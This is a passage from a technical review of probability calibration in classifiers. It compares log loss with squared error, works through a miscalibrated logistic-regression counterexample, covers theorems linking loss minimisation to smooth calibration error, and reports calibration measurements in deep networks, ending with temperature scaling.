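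Far from the data, the Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty, as most users would hope. The mixture model also reported high uncertainty there, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, probably because of numerical errors where the data were thin. Grefsrud and colleagues then gave both classes the same distribution, so that the right probability was 0.5 everywhere. In this test, the Gaussian process's uncertainty shrank to almost nothing even far from the data. The evidential network could produce the right probability there, but with almost no uncertainty. Only the mixture model kept its uncertainty at about 0.29, the standard deviation of a flat distribution over p.

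They also found that the uncertainty of all six methods was roughly proportional to √(q(1 − q)), with a different constant for each, so it mostly repeated information already in q. The experiment is small, with two main data sets in two dimensions, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it. But the networks failed on an easy problem, even after a search over many training settings.

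Pairs of outcomes would not have prevented this failure. The guarantees for paired training and correction hold only for the population that supplied the pairs, and unfamiliar regions by definition supplied none. For inputs from such regions, Grefsrud and colleagues suggest anomaly detection or a model of the inputs' density. Either can run alongside a classifier that outputs a single probability.

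## Log loss compared with squared error

Squared error, (q − y)², is also strictly proper, so the consistency argument for log loss applies to it. The two losses differ in how training proceeds, how much data it needs, and which probabilities a model converges to when it can't express the true ones.

Developers usually train ordinary classifiers with log loss, but some developers of language models choose squared error. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which a language model writes an answer together with its confidence. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for a low squared error in its confidence.

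### Correcting a confident mistake

For one case, the slope of log loss at the logit is q − y. The slope of squared error is

2(q − y) q(1 − q).

The factor q(1 − q) is the slope of the sigmoid, which is almost flat near 0 and 1. It cancels out of the gradient with respect to the logit for log loss but not for squared error. If a network outputs 0.001 and the outcome is 1, this gradient is −0.999 under log loss and −0.002 under squared error, so squared error barely corrects the mistake. For an outcome of 1, the squared-error correction is strongest at q = 1/3, where the gradient is −0.296, and it shrinks toward zero as q falls further.

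Squared error also makes training less reliable because, as Buja and colleagues show, it is not convex in the logit. Even a logistic regression trained with it may therefore have local minima that are not global. They also show that every strictly proper loss has a matching output function that restores convexity. For squared error, that function is linear, with no sigmoid, so it can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

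Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, argue for the linear output. They code the labels as −1 and 1, so the best output is 2p − 1, from which a user can easily recover the probability p. They prove that very wide networks trained this way converge to the true probability at every input. They argue that a network trained with log loss cannot do so if its logits are bounded, because a probability of 0 or 1 requires an infinite logit. The objection is correct, but the effect is small in absolute terms, since a network whose logits cannot exceed 5 can still output 0.993.

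Squared error's weak correction is an advantage when the label is wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives an ordinary e-mail a 0.001 chance of being spam, but an annotator has mistakenly marked it as spam. Under log loss, the gradient from this e-mail is about twice as large as the gradient from a case with an output of 0.5. Under squared error, it is about 1/125 as large as the gradient from that case. The e-mail also adds 6.9 to the total log loss, while no single case can add more than 1 to the total squared error.

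Squared error protects against wrong labels only when fitting the model involves a compromise between cases, as it does for most models. With plenty of data, a flexible model learns the frequencies of the recorded labels, mistakes included, under either loss. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, prove that no convex proper loss is robust to mislabelling. With squared error on a sigmoid output, a flagrantly wrong label can have little influence on the fit because the loss levels off, which a convex loss cannot do once it starts rising.

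### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the true probability is 0.9. The table shows how much each output adds to the lowest achievable expected loss.

| Output q | Extra log loss | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.0100 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.0081 |
| 0.999 | 0.367 | 0.0098 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.0100 |

If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² more than it would be for a forecast of p, so the excess depends only on the distance from the truth. When p is 0.9, raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 more than doubles the excess log loss, because the other outcome, which has a 10% chance, now gets a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, of two forecasts equally far from the truth, the less confident one always has the lower expected log loss.

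The two losses can therefore rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. A forecaster who says 0.99 can beat one who says 0.8 on squared error but lose to them on log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, so a developer has to choose the loss that suits the application.

Rare events are the strongest case for log loss. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.01 and a model predicts 0.0001. This underestimate raises the expected log loss from 0.056 to 0.092, an increase of 65%, but it raises the expected squared error by only 1%. Someone who compares models on squared error could easily miss the mistake, even though the prediction is too low by a factor of 100.

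*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains this by the fact that log loss responds to relative differences between forecasts, while squared error responds to absolute differences. It suggests log loss for alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also describes log loss as better suited to rare events. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

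### Each loss as an average over decisions

Buja and colleagues build both losses from the same parts, so the difference between them can be stated exactly. In a decision like the umbrella one, a person acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold c. If the costs are scaled to sum to 1, acting needlessly costs c and failing to act when needed costs 1 − c, which are 0.25 and 0.75 for the umbrella.

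Now add up the costs of relying on a forecast q over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with a weight ω(c) on each. If the outcome is 1, people with thresholds above q failed to act, and the total is

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) ω(c) dc.

If the outcome is 0, people with thresholds below q acted needlessly, and the total is

∫ from 0 to q of c ω(c) dc.

With a constant weight of 2, these totals are (1 − q)² and q², which is squared error. With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −log q and −log(1 − q), which is log loss. Essentially every proper loss for yes-or-no outcomes is such a weighted total. The weight in log loss is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and 101 at 0.99, so log loss gives far more weight to decisions that depend on near-certainty.

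Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, illustrate the choice of training loss with a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman might stay ashore if the chance of a storm exceeds 0.25, while a restaurant owner might cut staff only if it exceeds 0.75. The training loss determines how much each person's decision counts. Log loss and squared error both weight the two decisions equally, and Elliott and colleagues see no general reason to do so.

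*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same construction to train language models. It averages a reward for answering or abstaining over a range of risk thresholds. A uniform distribution of thresholds produces a squared-error reward, and a different distribution produces one resembling log loss.

A developer who knows which probability threshold matters can choose a loss that puts most of its weight there. Buja and colleagues tested this on 4,000 artificial points whose true probability rises like a spiral staircase. The boundary at each probability level is straight, but the boundaries are not parallel, so no single logistic regression fits them all. Ordinary logistic regression put the 0.3 boundary nearly parallel to the 0.5 boundary. Fitting with a loss weighted around 0.3 gave a boundary close to the true one.

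In a test on medical records of 724 Pima women, some with diabetes, each method was run on 200 random splits of the data. A loss weighted towards high probabilities gave significantly lower costs than log loss at a threshold of 0.95. The gain was borderline at 0.9, and the weighted loss did slightly worse at 0.5.

### How much data each loss needs

Minimising log loss is maximum likelihood estimation. If the model class contains the truth, it is therefore efficient, meaning that with large samples no other standard estimator has a smaller variance. Minimising squared error does not have this advantage.

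The reason is that log loss weights each outcome by the inverse of its variance, as in the thermometer example. An outcome with probability 0.99 is a much more precise measurement than one with probability 0.5. Squared error weights every outcome equally, which amounts to assuming that they are all equally noisy.

Squared error can require nearly twice as many cases as log loss to estimate a parameter with the same precision. Suppose the true logit is θx with θ = 1, and x is 1 for half the cases and 4 for the other half. The true probabilities are then 0.731 and 0.982. By the standard large-sample formula, the estimate of θ from n cases has variance 4.17/n under log loss and 8.07/n under squared error.

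Efficiency matters less when the model is wrong. Buja and colleagues argue that, with one yes-or-no outcome per input, bias from a poorly fitting model is usually a bigger problem than variance. The 2014 paper *Minimum scoring rule inference* describes the general approach, which lets statisticians give up some efficiency for robustness or easier computation.

### The closest model under each loss

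When no model in the class gives the true probabilities, minimizing log loss selects the model with the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, and minimizing squared error selects the one with the lowest average (q − p)². These can be different models however much data the developer has.

Elliott and colleagues measured the difference with a million simulated cases. In one simulation, x varies evenly between 0 and 10 and the true logit is the square root of x, but the model can only set the logit to θx. Minimizing log loss gave θ = 0.43, and minimizing squared error gave θ = 0.57.

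| Input x | True probability | Fitted with log loss | Fitted with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

The squared-error fit is closer to the truth at x = 2, where the probability is moderate. At x = 10, the true chance of a 0 is 4.1%. The squared-error fit gives 0.3%, while the log-loss fit gives 1.3%, which is still too low but much closer in relative terms.

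The choice of loss also changes decisions. Someone who acts when the probability exceeds 0.9 should act when x exceeds 4.8. The model fitted with log loss puts this threshold at 5.1 and the one fitted with squared error puts it at 3.9, so they lead to different decisions on about one input in eight. In a second simulation the two losses gave 0.60 and 0.51, and in a third, where the true function and the inputs were symmetric, both gave 0.22.

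Elliott and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve when a model is trained with the same loss used to evaluate them, using only 120 training cases at a time. In the second simulation, training on squared error gave a lower squared error on new cases than training on log loss in 75% of runs. In the square-root simulation it did so in only 47%, because the squared-error estimates of θ varied over a range three times as wide as the log-loss estimates, and this extra noise outweighed the benefit of training on the evaluation loss.

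### Measurements of calibration

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found squared error at least as accurate as log loss on 22 of 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. Most of those tasks have more than two classes, for which log loss is minus the log of the probability given to the right class.

Results on calibration appear to conflict. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained standard image networks with their version of squared error. On CIFAR-10 the calibration error was 1.0%, against 2.8% for log loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was 6.8% against 9.4%. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) found log loss better calibrated than squared error in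 26 of 32 comparisons, often by a wide margin.

Most of that conflict comes from how the researchers converted outputs into probabilities. Hui and colleagues trained the raw outputs towards 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, then applied the softmax function, which exponentiates the outputs and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With ten classes, perfect outputs give a confidence of e/(e + 9), or 0.23. A network that is right 97.7% of the time with 23% confidence has a calibration error of about 75%, the figure Hui and colleagues report for handwritten digits. Hu and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they used the formula that matches the loss.

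Hui and colleagues propose adding a squared penalty on the outputs for the wrong classes to log loss. Models trained with the combined loss were better calibrated than those trained with either loss alone in 26 of the 32 comparisons, but the combined loss is not proper. When the true probability of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.9, its expected value is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.73. It probably improves calibration by making predictions less confident, which offsets the overconfidence of large networks.

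*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) trained networks with the Brier score, which is squared error applied to softmax probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had a test log loss of 1.79 when trained with log loss and 1.11 when trained with squared error. The network trained with log loss had the higher test log loss because it had become overconfident on its training data. Dividing all the logits by a single constant chosen on held-out images reversed the order, giving 1.05 for the network trained with log loss and 1.12 for the one trained with squared error. On CIFAR-10, training with squared error still gave a slightly lower test log loss after this scaling, 0.196 against 0.215.

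In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) compared losses on small training sets, where the large-sample guarantees help least. They trained a 50-layer network from scratch on 2,000 or 5,000 images, five times for each setting, and did not rescale the logits. Their own loss, GenCE, divides the probability of the right class by the sum of the probabilities the model gives that class across the training batch, so raising the confidence in a class by the same factor for every image does not lower the loss. The table gives the average expected calibration error in percent. Mini-ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

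| Data set | Training images | Log loss | Squared error | GenCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7.82 | 7.65 | 6.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 14.82 | 14.38 | 10.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 15.14 | 14.26 | 10.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 28.34 | 27.58 | 22.32 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 5,000 | 23.00 | 22.07 | 13.24 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 2,000 | 32.94 | 32.55 | 23.82 |

Models trained with squared error were better calibrated than those trained with log loss in all six settings, but by less than one percentage point each time, and several of the gaps are within the variation between runs. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 5,000 images had a much larger effect, cutting the calibration error of models trained with log loss by 7 to 13 points. Accuracy was also close between the two losses, with squared error ahead in seven of twelve settings.

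GenCE beat both on accuracy in all twelve settings. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper under a certain condition. For binary outcomes, the condition is only that the true probability differs between some inputs. If the probability were the same for every input, every constant output would have the same loss, so the model could not learn the base rate. Their experiments cover only image datasets with ten or more classes, so they don't show how much GenCE would help a binary classifier.

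Two other comparisons also show small or inconsistent differences. *h-calibration* (2025) recalibrated trained classifiers with log loss and with squared error, and neither was consistently better across 17 measures. *SanSi* (2026) trained a decision model by reinforcement learning with a reward that follows the slope of squared error. Its calibration error averaged 0.076 over three runs, compared with 0.093 for a supervised loss, and was lower in every run. Accuracy stayed within a point. The training procedure changed along with the loss, so the improvement may not be due to squared error.

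## When a model that minimises log loss is calibrated, and when it is not

The consistency argument for log loss assumes that the model can express the true probabilities and that there is enough data to find them. Otherwise, training finds at best the closest model in the class. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, ask how to interpret a "60% chance of rain" from such a model, which may predict poorly on certain kinds of days. If the model is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days that get this forecast, so it matters whether the closest model is also calibrated.

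### A miscalibrated logistic regression

A model that minimises log loss need not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single input feature x. Half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The classes overlap only between −1 and 1, where they are equally common, so the true probability of class 1 rises in steps from 0 below −1 to 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1.

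A logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to this staircase. The curve with the lowest expected log loss passes through 0.5 at x = 0 and has a logit of about 1.45x.

| Input x | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The fitted probability strictly increases with x, so each forecast corresponds to exactly one x, and the fraction of positive labels at that forecast is the staircase's value at that x. Labels are positive half the time for every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81, and always for forecasts above 0.81. The model is overconfident in the middle and underconfident at the ends, with an average gap of about 0.12 between forecast and frequency. More data would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data.

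The model class includes a perfectly calibrated model, the logistic regression with a slope of 0, which predicts 0.5 for every case when half of the cases are 1s. Its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted curve and 0.347 for the true probabilities, so minimising log loss selects the fitted curve instead. Most users would also prefer the fitted curve, because it separates the classes fairly well. But Błasiok and colleagues point out that the scikit-learn user guide said logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly, and that is false as a general claim.

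### What logistic regression does guarantee

Logistic regression still satisfies some exact conditions that fall short of calibration. They follow from the slope of log loss at the logit, q − y, because at the minimum the slope with respect to the constant and to every weight is zero. Writing x_ij for feature j of training case i, this means

Σ (q_i − y_i) = 0, and Σ (q_i − y_i) x_ij = 0 for every feature j.

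The first condition makes the average prediction equal to the frequency of 1s in the training data. The others make the residuals (outcome minus prediction) uncorrelated with each feature. In the counterexample, the model overestimates between 0 and 1 and underestimates above 1, and these errors cancel when weighted by x.

These conditions are most useful when a feature marks a group. If a feature is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the predictions for smokers average to the share of smokers in the training data who fell ill. A developer concerned about a particular group can therefore add an indicator for it. In the counterexample, indicators for "x below −1" and "x above 1" would let the model reproduce the whole staircase.

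The logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the residuals are uncorrelated with the logit too. Multiplying all the logits by a single constant therefore cannot lower the training loss. Temperature scaling, a popular fix for overconfident networks, rescales the logits in this way. It would change nothing in the counterexample, because the errors come from the shape of the curve.

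These results hold exactly only on the training cases and only without a penalty on the weights. A penalty moves the weights away from the values at which the feature conditions hold, although the average prediction still matches the base rate if the penalty does not apply to the constant term.

### Calibration and the loss after relabelling

A more general test applies a function κ to the model's outputs, replacing each output q with κ(q), so that all cases with the same output get the same new prediction. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such function lowers a strictly proper loss.

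Suppose first that the model is calibrated. Among the cases with output q, a fraction q have outcome 1, so q is the single number with the lowest expected loss for that group. Replacing q with κ(q) cannot lower that loss. This is true of every group, so no relabelling κ lowers the overall expected loss.

Suppose the model is not calibrated, and let c(q) be the frequency of 1s among the cases with output q. Then c(q) differs from q for some share of the cases. Relabelling every q as c(q) lowers the expected loss in those cases, because the loss is strictly proper, and leaves it unchanged in the rest, so it lowers the loss overall.

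Neither half of the proof requires the model's probabilities to be close to the true ones. For example, a decision tree sorts cases into leaves and assigns one probability to each leaf. Any relabelling of its outputs gives another tree with the same leaves. If training has found the probability for each leaf that minimises log loss on a population, the tree is calibrated on that population, however crudely it sorts the cases.

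*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any proper loss, the amount by which the best relabelling reduces the loss is the model's calibration error. For log loss, this is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from c(q) to q. The remaining loss is the refinement error, which reflects how well the outputs separate the cases. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier table of rain forecasts has a loss of 0.640. Relabelling her 95% and 5% as 80% and 20% cuts it to 0.500, so 0.140 of her loss is calibration error.

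The loss of the logistic counterexample splits in the same way. Its outputs rank the inputs correctly, so relabelling them recovers the full staircase and cuts the loss from 0.424 to 0.347. The model's entire excess loss over the true probabilities is therefore calibration error. The constant 0.5 has no calibration error, so its whole loss of 0.693 is refinement error.

### The post-processing gap

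Arbitrary relabelling is too generous a test for practical use. Most forecasts from a neural network are distinct, so on any finite sample the best relabelling would simply memorise the outcomes. No network could express every such function either. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle changes to the logit,

z → z + δ(z),

where δ stays between −4 and 4 and never changes by more than its input does. The post-processing gap is the amount by which the best such change would lower the expected log loss.

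They pair this with a matching measure of miscalibration, the smooth calibration error computed on logits. It is the largest possible average of (y − q)·η(z), where η is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes by at most a quarter per unit of logit. If a model outputs 0.8 for every case and 70% of the cases are 1, the best η is −1 everywhere and the error is 0.10. In general, η is weighted towards a range of forecasts, and the error is large if 1s in that range are consistently more or less frequent than forecast.

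The usual measure, the expected calibration error, can jump when forecasts barely change. The smooth calibration error avoids this by limiting how fast η can change. Suppose a model predicts a 0.5 chance of rain every day and it rains on half the days. Its expected calibration error is zero. If it instead predicts 0.501 on each rainy day and 0.499 on each dry one, its expected calibration error jumps to almost 0.5, though no forecast has moved by more than 0.001. Its smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.0005.

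Writing s for the smooth calibration error, Błasiok and colleagues prove that

2s² ≤ gap ≤ 4s.

The derivative of log loss with respect to the logit z is q − y, which increases by between 0 and ¼ per unit of z. Changing a logit by δ therefore changes the loss by at least (q − y)δ and at most (q − y)δ + δ²/8. For the left-hand inequality, let δ = 4sη, where η attains s. The average loss then changes by at most −4s² + 2s² = −2s², so the saving is at least 2s². For the right-hand inequality, the saving from any allowed δ is at most the average of (y − q)δ, which is at most 4s because δ/4 is an allowed η.

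The first inequality guarantees that if no gentle change to the logits would reduce the log loss by more than 0.005 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), then s is at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05.

That 0.05 is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. In the logistic counterexample, the gap is about 0.042 and s is about 0.018, even though individual forecasts are off by as much as 0.31. The forecast of 0.79 is too high and the one at 0.83 is too low, but η cannot change much over so short a distance, so the two errors largely cancel in s. A small gap is therefore better evidence of calibration than the bound on s that follows from it.

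In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain what a small smooth error means when η is applied to the probability instead of the logit. This version of the error never exceeds the logit version, and it is within a factor of two of the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated combination of forecasts and outcomes. The nearest calibrated model that uses the same inputs can be much further away. If the first distance is 0.01, earlier work guarantees only that the second is at most 0.4.

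Forecasts can have a smooth calibration error as small as one likes, yet an abrupt relabelling can still cut a proper loss from 1 to 0. The forecaster who states 0.501 and 0.499 is a similar case, since anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the rain perfectly. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts before using them restores a guarantee against such relabellings, provided that the relabeller also has to use noisy forecasts. The guarantee covers bounded losses such as squared error, but not log loss, which has no upper limit.

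### Why deep networks might pass the test

The logistic regression in the counterexample has a post-processing gap because its logit must be a straight line in x, and bending that line would lower the loss. A deep network, however, can compute most gentle functions of its own logit with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this explains why many recent networks are fairly well calibrated without any correction.

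Part of Błasiok and colleagues' explanation is informal. If a simple function of the logit would noticeably lower the loss on new cases, the developers of a leading model could get that improvement by adding a layer or two, so they have probably already done so. Gradient descent might also find the improvement by itself, if a deep network can easily learn to apply that function to its logit. Błasiok and colleagues call this second idea speculative. They have no proof that ordinary training on realistic data yields a calibrated network, partly because nobody has precisely defined "ordinary training" or "realistic data".

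"When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?" proves a calibration guarantee for an idealised procedure that minimises expected squared error plus λ times the model's complexity, for example its depth. The class of models must contain every gentle post-processing of each of its members, and post-processing must add at most 1 to the complexity. If post-processing the chosen model lowered its loss by more than λ, the processed model would have a lower total and would have been chosen instead. Gentle post-processing can therefore lower the chosen model's loss by at most λ. When post-processing is applied to probabilities rather than logits, the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of the largest such reduction. A λ of 0.0025 thus guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.05.

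Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result without any complexity penalty. They consider networks with n nodes whose expected squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for a network of that size. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, such a network is calibrated to within √(α + ε), even on every sizeable group that a small network of k nodes can identify. With k = 10, α = 0.01 and ε = 0, the calibration error is at most 0.1 for all but at most 1,200 values of n.

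The proof uses the fact that if a network violates calibration, adding k nodes could lower its loss by more than α + ε. The best achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so adding k nodes can lower it by more than α at only a limited number of sizes. At any other size, a violation would imply that another network of the same size has a loss more than ε lower, which contradicts the assumption that the original network was within ε of the best.

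The theorem requires a nearly optimal network, but that network need not be able to represent the true probabilities. The theorem does not show whether gradient descent finds such a network or how much data that takes.

Both results concern the expected loss, which a developer can estimate only on cases the model has not trained on. A network that has memorised its training outcomes looks perfectly calibrated on them, because no relabelling of its predictions could lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why older image classifiers, which trained on small data sets for many passes, were poorly calibrated. Large language models typically train on most of their text only once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

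### Finite data with the right model

Limited data can also cause overconfidence without memorisation. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression in a setting that should suit it, where the outcomes follow a logistic model, the features are Gaussian, and there are many more cases than features. In a simulation with 2,000 cases and 100 features, the fitted model was overconfident at every level of confidence.

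Their theorem describes the limit in which the number of cases n and the number of features d grow in proportion. When the predicted probability is above 0.5, the true frequency is lower by roughly a constant times d/n. Below 0.5, the true frequency is symmetrically higher. Doubling the data with the same number of features therefore roughly halves the overconfidence. Noise in the sample makes the fitted weights too large and points them in a slightly wrong direction, so the logits are too extreme. The residual conditions do not prevent this because they are guaranteed only on the training cases, whose noise the weights have partly fitted.

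In classical statistics, by contrast, d stays fixed while n grows, and the error at a given forecast is then about as likely to be positive as negative. Bai and colleagues argue that letting d grow in proportion to n is more realistic. Their result covers only models trained without a penalty, and they expect a moderate penalty to reduce the error. Overconfidence also depends on the output function, since replacing the sigmoid with another function they construct makes the model underconfident at some levels.

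The problem is far worse when there are more features than cases. A logistic regression can then classify every training case correctly, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights for as long as it runs. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the log loss on new cases then grows without limit, and that the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones stays above a positive constant.

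If training stops at the right moment, however, that distance shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, even with infinitely many features. The result again assumes Gaussian features and outcomes that follow a logistic model. The best stopping time also depends on the true weights, so developers cannot use the theorem to find it. When the logistic model is wrong, Wu and colleagues can still bound the loss but not the error in the probabilities.

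Developers usually stop training when the loss on a held-out validation set is lowest. Berta and colleagues argue that this is a compromise, because calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different times during training. They analyse a penalised logistic regression on two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The refinement error depends only on the direction of the weights. The calibration error is zero only when the length of the weights matches how well that direction separates the classes. The best direction and the right length generally require different penalty strengths.

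In this model, multiplying all the weights by a single suitable constant removes the calibration error without changing the refinement error. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the stopping point by the validation loss after such a rescaling, and then rescaling the final model. This result depends heavily on the Gaussian clouds, since rescaling achieves nothing in the logistic counterexample.

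### Guarantees for trained models

*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends the post-processing argument from expected loss to training on a finite sample. It considers models that minimise the average training loss plus a standard penalty, λ times the squared size of the function. If the class contains every gentle post-processing of its members, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + err), where err measures how far the optimiser is from the minimum. On new data, the bound gains a term for the complexity of the class and another that shrinks like 1/√n.

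The condition on the class is hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami check it for kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training cases. It holds for the Laplace kernel, a common similarity function, with one input variable but not with two or more, and it fails for the Gaussian kernel with any number. They prove a looser bound for the cases where it fails. The single-variable case is still useful because recalibrating a finished model means fitting a function of one number, its logit.

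The penalty has to balance two errors. A larger λ worsens the fit to the training data, and a smaller one lets the model chase noise. For the Laplace kernel with one input, the bound on new data, whether the model trains on log loss or squared error, is roughly

√λ + 30/√(nλ).

With a million cases, the best λ is 0.03, which gives a bound of about 0.35. A smooth calibration error of 0.35 would be very bad, so at realistic sample sizes the theorem is more useful for showing the direction of the effects than for estimating their size. In Fujisawa and Futami's simulations, the error fell as n grew. A very strong penalty also brought it close to zero under log loss, but only because the model predicted the base rate for every case.

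Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that depends on the complexity of the class and shrinks as n grows. They then bound the training error using the residuals, because when the residuals are small, their average weighted by η is also small. Neither step requires the class to contain the post-processings of its own models.

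The training error of boosted decision trees, which add up many small corrections, falls in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The proof requires trees at least as deep as the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, such a tree can have about a million leaves, so the bound on new data is useless unless n is far above a million. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice.

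Their results for kernel boosting and for neural networks with one hidden layer assume that some function separates the two classes in the training data with a fixed margin. Under that assumption, enough data and suitable settings can make both the smooth calibration error and the misclassification rate as small as desired. No model can bring the misclassification rate close to zero unless the inputs almost determine the outcomes, so these guarantees cover a task like recognising handwritten digits but not a forecast for mornings that have a 70% chance of rain.

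## Calibration measured in trained neural networks and language models

None of these theorems covers a large network trained in the ordinary way, so researchers have had to measure calibration. They typically train a classifier with log loss, run it on cases held out of training, and compare its confidence with how often it was right.

### From small networks to large ones

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary classification tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found the opposite for newer networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an average confidence close to its accuracy and an expected calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, and its expected calibration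 error was 16.5%.

Guo and colleagues trained 19 combinations of network and data set, on images and on documents, and most had a calibration error between 4% and 10%. Only two had a calibration error below 1%, and those two misclassified just 2% and 3% of cases, which left little room for overconfidence.

Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that later image classifiers built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tend to be well calibrated. But in *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) still describe neural networks as often poorly calibrated, and their experiments use a 101-layer ResNet trained from scratch on small images, much like the networks of 2017.

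### How fitted labels push probabilities to 0 and 1

A network that classifies every training case correctly can still lower its training loss by increasing the magnitude of its logits. The derivative of log loss with respect to the logit is q − y, which shrinks as q approaches the label but never reaches zero, so further training keeps pushing the logits away from zero.

Suppose a network gives every case a logit of size m, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and is right on all its training cases and 90% of new ones. Its average training loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is m higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so the network's average loss on new cases is log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1m.

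| Size of logit, m | Stated confidence | Training loss | Loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

The network gives the same yes-or-no answers in every row, so its accuracy stays at 90%. The loss on new cases is lowest when its confidence is also 90%. The training loss keeps falling as confidence rises above 90%, so an optimiser that minimises only the training loss keeps raising the confidence.

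When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, lowering the learning rate halfway through training immediately reduced both the error rate and the log loss on test images. The log loss then began to rise, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who cares about accuracy would keep training through this phase, even though the predicted probabilities get worse.

Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both findings are consistent with the mechanism, since bigger networks fit their labels more easily and weight decay limits the size of the logits. Networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, were also worse calibrated, for reasons that are less clear. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

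Logistic regression with too many features for its data drifts in the same way, as the previous section described. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Probability Estimation* that its probabilities eventually collapse to 0 and 1.

### Temperature scaling

The table suggests a repair. Dividing a logit of 10 by 4.55 turns a confidence of 0.99995 into 0.90 and cuts the loss on new cases from 1.000 to 0.325. Guo and colleagues call the divisor the temperature, T. They freeze the trained network and choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases:

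q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. No probability crosses 0.5, so the accuracy stays the same. Choosing the temperature by minimising log loss on held-out data works well, even though the network overfitted the same loss during training, because a single parameter cannot overfit thousands of held-out outcomes.

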